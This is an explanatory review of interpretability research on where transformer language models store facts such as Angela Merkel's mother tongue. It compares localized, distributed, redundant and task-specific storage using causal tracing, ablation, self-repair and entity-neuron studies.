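# Whether transformer language models store the same fact in several layers, and what this means for recall, editing and testing

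## How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a good model will predict "German". The information that links Merkel to German is in the model's weights rather than in a database. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. They are divided among dozens of layers, which process the text one after another.

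Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). They disagree about whether the fact is stored in one layer, in pieces across several, or in more than one place. The Merkel prompt comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), in which Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg ran prompts like it through Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights and record or change the numbers inside the model as it runs. Most of the evidence on where facts are stored comes from open-weight models because the experiments need that access.

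### From words to scores

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, the 2019 model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It splits rarer names into several tokens, so the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), in a table it learned in training. At this point the vector for "Merkel" contains no information about the rest of the sentence, not even the "Angela" before it.

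Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

or, in words, new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output. Here $i$ is the token position and $\ell$ the layer. The equation leaves out some details, chiefly a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.

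The attention output $a$ is the only term that brings in information from other positions. It is produced by several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and earlier ones only, uses them to average information from those positions' vectors, and adds the result to the current position's vector. A head can therefore bring information from "Merkel" to "is", or from "mother tongue" to "Merkel". The latter would be impossible if the prompt were "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", because "mother tongue" would come after "Merkel".

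The multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes its output $m$ separately at each position. In most models, it takes the sum of the old vector and the attention output, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to that sum.

Because every step is an addition, the updates unroll into a single sum:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell} \right)$$

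The vector after the last layer $L$ is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that some components do this. Its detailed analysis covers toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but large transformers have the same additive structure.

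At the final position, the "is" of the Merkel prompt, the model multiplies the finished vector by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model answers "German" if that token has the highest logit.

### The MLP as a memory

MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a reading of them that most later work on facts has adopted. Without its bias terms, an MLP computes

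$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The rows $k_i$ of the first matrix are keys. Multiplying the incoming vector by a key gives a score for how well the two match, and the function $f$ turns this score into a coefficient, typically setting negative scores to zero. Each key is paired with a value $v_i$ in the second matrix, and the MLP's output is the sum of the values weighted by their coefficients. On this view, some key in some layer matches the vector for Angela Merkel, and its value pushes the vector towards "German".

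The evidence for the keys was fairly strong. The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer and collected the 25 training passages that best matched each one. Graduate students read the passages and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, these were mostly surface patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

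The results for the values were weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed its key's best-matching passage in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but still low, and in the lower ten layers the agreement was close to zero. A single key-value pair also did not usually determine a layer's top token. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every pair in it. Because the study looked at patterns in running text, it could not show that a particular fact has its own dedicated pair.

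Current models use a slightly different MLP, in which an extra "gate" matrix helps set each coefficient. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that the key-value reading also applies to models such as Llama 3.1 8B, because the output is still a weighted sum of values.

There is also more direct evidence that an MLP can hold facts on its own. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, start from a strict definition. An MLP $g$ stores a set of facts if, for every key $k_i$, its output scores higher against the right value $v_{f(i)}$ than against any other value $v_j$:

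$$\langle g(k_i), v_{f(i)} \rangle > \langle g(k_i), v_j \rangle$$

They calculated weights that satisfy this condition, without the usual training. When they replaced the MLP of a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts, the model gave the new answers, and its predictions on other text got only about 3% worse. Because the model had only one layer, this experiment could not test whether transformers store the same fact in several layers.

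### Patching, ablation and the logit lens

To find out which parts of a large model matter for a fact, researchers mostly interfere with a run and watch the answer.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run. For example, one can save the vector at "Merkel" after some layer, run "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and put the saved vector in at "Gates". If the answer changes from "English" to "German", the vector carried enough information to decide it. (Causal tracing is a variant that garbles the subject's name and then restores vectors from the clean run.)

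Researchers ablate a component, or switch it off, to see what the model can no longer do. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with the component's average output. If ablation has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the component may have been unused or another may have done the same job in its place.

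The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from a middle layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, and it reveals correlations rather than causes. Later layers may displace the top token at layer 10, and information that the model relies on need not appear as a top token, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts. The lens also seems to be less reliable in large models. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), it agreed less with lenses trained for the purpose on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than on GPT-2, although it still identified the most important attention heads.

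### The three-stage account

The standard description of recall dates from 2023, when Geva and colleagues applied such methods to a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 single-fact prompts that it completed correctly.

The first stage takes place at the last token of the subject. Using the logit lens, the team found that the vector at that position gains information related to the subject as it passes through the layers. In GPT-2's layer 40, the vector for "Iron Man" gave high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". To measure this enrichment, they calculated the share of the 50 top-scoring tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the early MLP outputs at that position to zero for ten layers in a row cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same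 to attention cut it by less than 30%, so the early MLPs supply most of the enrichment. Some of it is present before any layer runs. In GPT-2, the best of a subject's tokens averaged 19% on the same measure at that point.

In the second stage, information about the relation reaches the final position. The researchers blocked attention from the final position to chosen parts of the prompt, over a window of several layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers. The effects occurred in this order whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. For the Merkel prompt, this means that the vector at "is" receives information about the mother tongue relation before it receives information from "Merkel".

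The last stage is extraction, in which attention heads at the final position pull the relevant attribute out of the enriched subject vector. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs at the same position. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject vector itself, so the heads did more than pass along the top-ranked token. Extraction also fell by up to half when the team patched in subject vectors from early layers, before much enrichment had happened.

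At least some facts may be stored partly in attention weights, not only in MLPs. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. These percentages come from a version of the logit lens, which is only approximate. The blocking experiments also cannot rule out that some information had already moved between positions in earlier layers.

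Later work has kept the general sequence but found its stages less distinct. Yao and colleagues traced "The official language of France is" through GPT-2 and found a head in layer 14 that moves information from "France" to the final position and whose output already contains "French". "French" became the top token after the MLP of layer 17, but its rank had risen gradually through the early and middle layers, which fits poorly with the idea that the model extracts the fact in a single late step. Hochman and colleagues, summarizing the literature, add a step before enrichment in which early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token, so that the vector at "Merkel" comes to represent Angela Merkel.

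The three stages do not fully explain how models recall facts that change over time. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four open-weight models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The year affected the answer in two ways. It altered the vector at the end of the player's name, much as expected from the 2023 account. Information about the year also reached the final position directly, where MLPs in the upper layers turned it into a preference for the right club. Late MLPs thus play a larger part in choosing an answer than they do in the three-stage account.

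### Why the layout leaves the question open

None of this establishes how many layers store the link between Merkel and German. That is hard to determine because, in the layer equation, every layer adds its output to the same vector. Suppose that one direction in the vector at "Merkel" represents "speaks German", and that the model answers correctly only if the heads at the final position receive it at a strength of at least ten. The MLP in layer 5 could write all ten. The MLPs in layers 3 to 7 could write two each, in which case all five are necessary. Or layers 4 and 9 could each write ten, and the model could lose either one and still answer correctly. The heads receive only the total, not each layer's contribution. At the final position, the layers' contributions to the score for "German" are also added together.

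Layers also build on one another. The MLP in layer 7 may hold nothing about Merkel and only convert layer 3's output into a form that the attention heads can use, but removing it would still destroy the answer. Switching off ten early MLPs together, as Geva and colleagues did, would erase "speaks German" in all of these cases.

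## Four things "stored in several layers" can mean

Researchers make four claims about where a model keeps a fact such as Merkel's mother tongue. The simplest is that one main site, either a single layer or a few neighbouring ones, supplies the link between Merkel and German. Under distributed storage, several layers each hold part of the link, and the model needs the parts together. Under redundant storage, more than one set of weights holds the whole link, and each set is enough to produce the answer. Under task-specific storage, the weights that complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" differ from the weights that pick "German" out of a multiple-choice list.

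Some of these claims can be true at once. For instance, a model could hold two copies of a fact, each spread over four layers.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The claims predict different results when someone interferes with the model. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, use three tests to decide whether a set of neurons and attention heads holds a fact. For necessity, they zero-ablate those components and check whether the model loses the answer. For sufficiency, they take the components' outputs from a normal run, patch them into a run with the subject's name replaced by a placeholder such as "xx", and check whether the answer comes back. For specificity, they repeat both steps on other facts and on other kinds of question about the same fact, where neither step should have much effect. Without the specificity test, a layer that assembles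 the pieces of every name could be mistaken for the place where the model stores Merkel's mother tongue.

If a fact has one main site, removing that site should destroy the answer, and restoring it alone should bring the answer back. If the fact is distributed, removing any part should destroy the answer, but restoring one part alone should not bring it back. If there are redundant copies, the model should still answer after losing either copy, and restoring either one alone should bring the answer back. These three claims predict little about whether a removal would affect only that answer, because the same weights may serve other facts. Task-specific storage, however, predicts that removing the weights behind a multiple-choice answer would leave the answer to an open question about the same fact intact.

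If a late layer passes a sufficiency test, this may mean only that the answer had reached that layer, because an output patched in from a normal run reflects the computation in every earlier layer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair. Patching in the neuron's output is enough to restore "Prize", although the neuron could not have produced that output without the head.

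### A toy example with three layers

Suppose that three layers add to the score for "German", and that the model gives this answer if the sum is more than 3.

| Contributions | Total | Remove one contributing layer | Keep only one contributing layer | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0, answer lost | 4, answer kept | One main site |
| (2, 2, 0) | 4 | 2, answer lost | 2, answer lost | Two necessary parts |
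| (4, 4, 0) | 8 | 4, answer kept | 4, answer kept | Two copies |
| (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 4, answer kept | 2, answer lost | Any two of three are enough |

The last row fits neither distributed nor redundant storage as defined above. Any two layers are sufficient, but no single layer is necessary or sufficient. Someone who tested the layers one at a time, by either method, would conclude that none of them mattered.

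The (4, 4, 0) row has a similar problem. Removing the first layer doesn't change the answer, and neither does removing the third, which contributes nothing. Only the score differs, falling from 8 to 4 without the first layer and staying at 8 without the third.

Removing layers in combination would settle these cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 triples and more than four billion subsets in all.

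Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such arrangements as logic gates. Two necessary parts form an AND gate, two copies form an OR gate, and inputs that each add their own share form an ADDER gate. The team sorted connections inside the smallest GPT-2 into these types and then removed one or two inputs to the same component. For AND gates, removing one input did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did very little, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The experiment shows that all three arrangements occur in a real model, but not how often they occur in factual recall, because the task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something. In the toy example, the layers' contributions are always added together, and the AND or OR behaviour comes entirely from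 the threshold.

In task-specific storage, each kind of question has its own set of layer contributions, such as (4, 0, 0) for an open question and (0, 4, 0) for a multiple-choice one. Researchers who asked only open questions would find one main site. If they removed the first layer and then switched to multiple choice, they would seem to find a spare copy. Elhelo and colleagues report sets of weights that come fairly close to this pattern.

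### Degenerate knowledge neurons

Redundant sets of weights may each have other functions too, which is called degeneracy, a term borrowed from biology. For example, two sets of neurons would both support the fact about Merkel, but one might also help with the capital of China and the other with the capital of the United States.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, looked for such sets among "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that respond consistently to a given fact. (A neuron here corresponds to one key-value pair.) Their definition requires that activating any one set $B_i$ gives the right answer about as much probability as activating all of them, and far more than activating none:

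$$P(\text{all sets}) \approx P(B_i) \gg P(\text{none}) \quad \text{for every } i$$

To find the sets, the researchers define a distance between neurons. Two neurons in adjacent layers are close if the connection between them is strong. For neurons in layers further apart, the distance is the length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. The method raises a distance threshold from zero, joining two neurons once it passes the distance between them. It keeps clusters that stay unchanged over a wide range of thresholds, and drops those that cannot produce the answer with high enough probability on their own. Two neurons in the same layer count as infinitely far apart, so they can join a cluster only through a neuron in another layer. Every set of two or more neurons therefore spans at least two layers. If the method works, it finds storage that is distributed within each set and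 redundant between sets, rather than a separate copy in each layer.

The team then switched off the sets one after another in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. As long as one set remained, the probability of the right answer fell by less than 20%. When they switched off the last set, it fell by about 40–60%. They measured how sudden this change was by dividing the gap between the final drop and the average earlier drop by the standard deviation of the earlier drops. This ratio averaged 26.82 for GPT-2, compared with 8.71 for the best of four other clustering methods. For Llama 2 the lead was much smaller, at 11.63 to 10.50. A high ratio can come from very even earlier drops as well as from a large final one, so the percentages are easier to interpret.

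These results support redundancy, with two reservations. First, the model kept roughly half of its original probability for the right answer even with every set switched off, so something outside these sets also supports the fact. Second, the main experiments test whether several sets support one fact, but not whether each set also serves different facts, which would distinguish degeneracy from plain redundancy. The paper also lists as limitations that its distances simplify how neurons are connected and that other researchers dispute the theory of knowledge neurons itself.

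The sets seem to matter when a model learns. After the team trained both models on altered facts, the weights of more than 80% of the degenerate neurons had changed substantially, compared with 61% of knowledge neurons in general in GPT-2 and 52% in Llama 2. Training only the degenerate neurons in Llama 2 taught it the new facts almost as well as training every neuron (68.2% accuracy against 69.2%), and it preserved far more of the old ones (62.9% against 35.7%).

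### Self-repair

The toy example assumes that each layer contributes the same amount whatever happens to the others. In a real model, each layer works from the output of earlier layers, so removing one changes what the later ones add.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance at the final position. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with output from other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the later layers also lose an input they may need.

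This was because later layers compensated. In one example, after the team ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. For layers around the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers called this the hydra effect, after the monster that regrows lost heads, and later papers mostly call it self-repair. An earlier guess was that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, caused it, but this model was trained without dropout.

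Self-repair can make an important layer look minor. If three layers contribute 4, 1 and 0 to the score, and the second makes up 70% of the loss when the first is removed, the second layer's contribution rises from 1 to 3.8. That is still enough for the model to answer "German". Removing the first layer lowers the score by only 1.2, although that layer supplied 4 of the original 5.

However, the drop can be smaller than expected even without a backup. Suppose instead that the second layer always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds, so the layers contribute (6, −2, 0) and the total is 4. Without the first layer, the second has nothing to subtract, so the total is 0. The score has fallen by 4 rather than 6, which looks like partial repair even though no other layer can supply the answer.

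Several studies suggest that much of what looks like self-repair works in a similar way. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that it sometimes overshot. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the vector entering that step, and normalisation then scales up what remains, including the other contributions to the right answer.

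Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair occurs because later components were already opposing the signal, and this opposition weakens when the signal is removed. They had four models judge factual statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They weakened and then reversed this signal in steps, rather than deleting it. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal has fallen to some level, but 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of these, 52 worked against the signal and 16 passed it on. These proportions may not hold for the rest of the model, because the researchers chose components whose outputs favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". A true/false verdict is also only one way of using a fact.

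Layers also oppose one another without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open-weight model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Information that appears after one layer may therefore be partly gone after the next, so it is risky to treat a layer's output as its lasting contribution. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so findings about storage in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

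### Whether the model uses its second route

If a model still gives an answer after the answer's main source is removed, it has a second route to that answer. This doesn't show that the model uses the second route when nothing is removed, though people often draw both conclusions.

In the (4, 4, 0) case, both copies contribute on every run. A dormant backup would instead contribute only after the first layer is removed, changing the contributions from (4, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 0). In both cases, the total after the removal is 4 and the model still answers "German". The totals differ only in the intact model, where they are 8 with two active copies and 4 with a dormant backup.

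The best-known candidates for dormant backups come from a task in which GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name's lead over the wrong one starts at 2.57 and falls by only 0.28 when all three are removed, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The team also proved that observing the intact model and ablating its components one at a time can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures how much each component matters before and after the main heads are removed. However, these heads copy a name from the prompt rather than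 recall a fact from the weights.

Even these backups are in dispute. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the same task and found that seven followed their straight-line rule, and that all seven opposed the main signal. Both explanations may be right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small open model. The contribution from backup heads grew, while the suppression by other heads fell almost to zero.

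For facts stored in the weights, Hochman and colleagues found alternative routes through the layers for most of the prompts they tested. They did this by controlling which layers could process the subject's name. They say it is unclear whether the model uses these routes when it runs without this intervention or whether they are leftovers from training.

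## The case for one main location

In its strongest form, the case for localization is that a model recalls facts about a subject in the MLPs of a few consecutive layers, at the last token of the subject's name. This does not require each fact to be stored in one neuron, or even one layer. On this view, earlier computation combines the tokens of the name, and later computation carries the result to the end of the prompt. If this is right, anyone studying how a model gets from "Merkel" to "German" can ignore most of its layers.

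Researchers still locate knowledge in a model and then intervene on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as an established procedure, but it also warns that transformers can represent the same information redundantly across many components.

### Causal tracing

The main evidence comes from a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced as causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

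1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save the vector at every token position after every layer.
2. In the noised run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put one saved vector back, at one position and after one layer. The later layers compute as usual from this mixture of clean and noised vectors.

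The recovery, or indirect effect, of the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{restored}(i,\ell)}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If "Seattle" has a probability of 8% in the noised run and 20% in the restored run, the indirect effect is 12 percentage points. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer shows which vectors contain enough information to recover the answer.

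### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a loss of 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. This peak at the subject, in layer 15, was the new finding. Another peak, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, was expected because the model is about to produce the answer there.

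The team tested the two parts of a layer separately by restoring only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They proposed that the middle MLPs add memorized properties to the subject's vector and that later attention copies them out, an explanation that anticipated the enrichment and extraction stages of the 2023 account. They also conjectured that a model could store any given fact equally well in any one of the middle MLPs.

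The pattern was similar in four other GPT-style models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the peak layers differed. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to models that take spoken input and also found the largest MLP effect in the middle layers of the language part, but the peak was less sharp on one of its two sets of facts.

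There were exceptions from the start. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". When it recalled where Mitsubishi Electric is located, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi".

### How narrow the peak is

A strong effect from patching a vector, such as one at layer 15, shows where information is present but not which weights supplied it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) also interpret tracing as showing where the model's vectors carry information, and they found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit.

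Meng and colleagues partly answered the first point. They repeated the restorations while holding the MLP outputs at the same position at their noised values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, whereas vectors from higher layers mostly kept it. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. So an early vector identifies the subject, but the MLPs still have to process it, and they have done so by the higher layers. This is good evidence that the middle MLPs contribute to recall, but the experiment disabled them together, so it doesn't show what each one contributes.

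The 6.6 points for MLPs have the same limitation. Restoring the output of one MLP at a time generally had a negligible effect, so the team restored ten in a row and plotted the result at the middle of the window. They took this to mean that the decisive information accumulates across layers. This resembles the (2, 2, 2) row of the toy example, where any two layers are enough but one is not. The paper most often cited for localization therefore found a region about ten layers wide rather than a single layer.

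Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the windows contribute to the peak. In GPT-2 XL, restoring three, five or ten MLPs together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high, respectively, as the sum of the effects of restoring them one by one. Some of this excess comes from measuring in probabilities. If the right answer starts at 1%, adding 2 to its logit raises it to about 7%, but adding 4 raises it to about 36%, so two equal contributions have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. But the excess was typically at least 20% across window sizes, measures and ways of corrupting the prompt, so measuring in probabilities doesn't fully explain it. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may also shield the layers inside it from noised information, or that several layers may jointly perform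 a step that none can perform alone.

Zhang and Nanda also compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, where it hardly stood out. Noise produces vectors unlike any that occurred in training, which may disrupt more than the model's information about the subject. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the original peak was an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

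Even the importance of the last subject token depends partly on the measure. When the subject was swapped for another, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens of the name in probability, but only 1.22 times in the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits. When noise was used instead, the ratio was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in the logit gap, so the middle tokens mattered more by the second measure.

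Averages also hide variation between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts separately in the 28-layer GPT-J. Editing methods usually change layers 4–9 of this model, but for many of the facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Each fact could still have one main region, but not the same one for every fact.

### Neurons for single entities

The strongest recent evidence for localization concerns single neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that each respond to one person, place or other entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, and 200 well-known entities.

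For each entity, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They rescaled each activation by the neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts, which gives a standardized value $z$. Then they ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

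A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the entity's name, and about equally strongly whatever the prompt asks about the entity. The top-ranked of more than half a million neurons is the candidate for that entity. Barack Obama's candidate is neuron 10941 in layer 2. The method searched all 28 layers, but for 99% of the entities the candidate was in layers 0–5. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

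To test whether the model depends on these neurons, the team reversed their activations rather than just switching them off. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale that compares its normal performance with its performance on unfamiliar names. Recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In this kind of test, the model lost facts about the entity without breaking down in general for 131 of the 200 candidates. The 69 failures included China, Berlin and Mark Twain.

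Reversing a layer's output is a harsher test than removing it, and it cannot rule out a second copy. In the (4, 4, 0) case of the toy example, the model can lose either copy and still give the answer. But multiplying the first layer's output by −3 gives −12 + 4 = −8, so the answer disappears even though the second copy is intact.

The team also tested whether activating one neuron is enough for the model to recall a fact about an entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector there to an average over many entities, and activated the neuron. They used the 109 questions for which the model, given the real name, had ranked a right answer among its five most likely next tokens. With the entity's own neuron activated, a right answer was again in the top five for 63.3% of the questions. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's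 neuron, this happened for 1.8%. Activating five neurons instead of one raised the number of entities with at least one success only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

That is a striking result for a single neuron, but the test conditions made success easier. The researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the success rate. The strongest setting multiplied the neuron's usual departure from the average by 200. They also scored only the first token of the answer.

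The neurons seem to respond to more than a particular spelling. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several languages. The paper shows this in detail only for these three entities. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities.

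The evidence is weaker for other models. The table shows how many of the 200 entities had a neuron that passed the reversal test, and how many of those also passed an activation test. The activation test required the right answer to regain at least 30% of its usual probability and clearly beat the controls.

| Model | Passed the reversal test | Also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
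| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, reversing a neuron also damaged recall about the control entity. In all four other model families, the candidates were typically deeper in the network and less concentrated, and different forms of a name led to the same neuron only 30–50% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a newer relative of the main model, also has its candidates in early layers, but the interventions worked less well there.

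### From the entity to the fact

Finding Obama's neuron does not show where the model stores the name of his wife. Reversing the neuron makes the model worse at facts about Obama in general, so the neuron fails the specificity test for any one of them. It adds the same vector, at varying strength, whether the question is about his spouse or his birthplace. Later layers must still use that vector to produce "Michelle" or "Hawaii", and those layers could store the individual facts in one place or in many. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to factual circuits that may themselves be distributed.

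Some neurons may not represent a single entity. The paper lists the same neuron for Japan and the Empire of Japan, for Troy and Helen of Troy, and for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The last two pairs suggest that these neurons partly detect a word in the name. However, "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" have different neurons.

There may also be little finer structure to find in the early MLPs. Most athletes' sports can't be inferred from their names, so a model has to memorize each case, and a memorized list has no underlying rule to find. In Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, the sport becomes gradually easier to read from the vector at the end of the name across the MLPs of layers 2 to 6. No single layer or small group of neurons does the lookup, and the layers build on one another rather than repeating the same work. It may therefore be best to treat these MLPs as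 one large lookup table that turns a name into attributes, and to study how later layers use the result.

This supports the localist view at the scale of the region, but not at any smaller scale. The evidence also covers only one type of fact, and failing to find structure does not prove there is none. The contrast with the entity neurons might be partly due to fame, since Yona and colleagues deliberately chose popular entities. A model could represent Obama with one neuron and most athletes with many, but nobody has tested this directly across both models.

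### Attention in Qwen models

The 2022 account places recall in MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested this account on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models trained further on output from DeepSeek's R1, and they mostly behaved like the models they came from.

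As in earlier work, causal tracing at the last subject token showed large effects in early MLPs for most GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen models, early attention also had large effects, which stood out more than those of the MLPs in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention layers.

Their second experiment supports the opposite conclusion. They restored a clean vector while holding either the attention or the MLP output at its noised value, in the layer where that component's effects were most concentrated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking attention this way reduced the recovery by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for the MLP. They argue that this test underestimates attention's role because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

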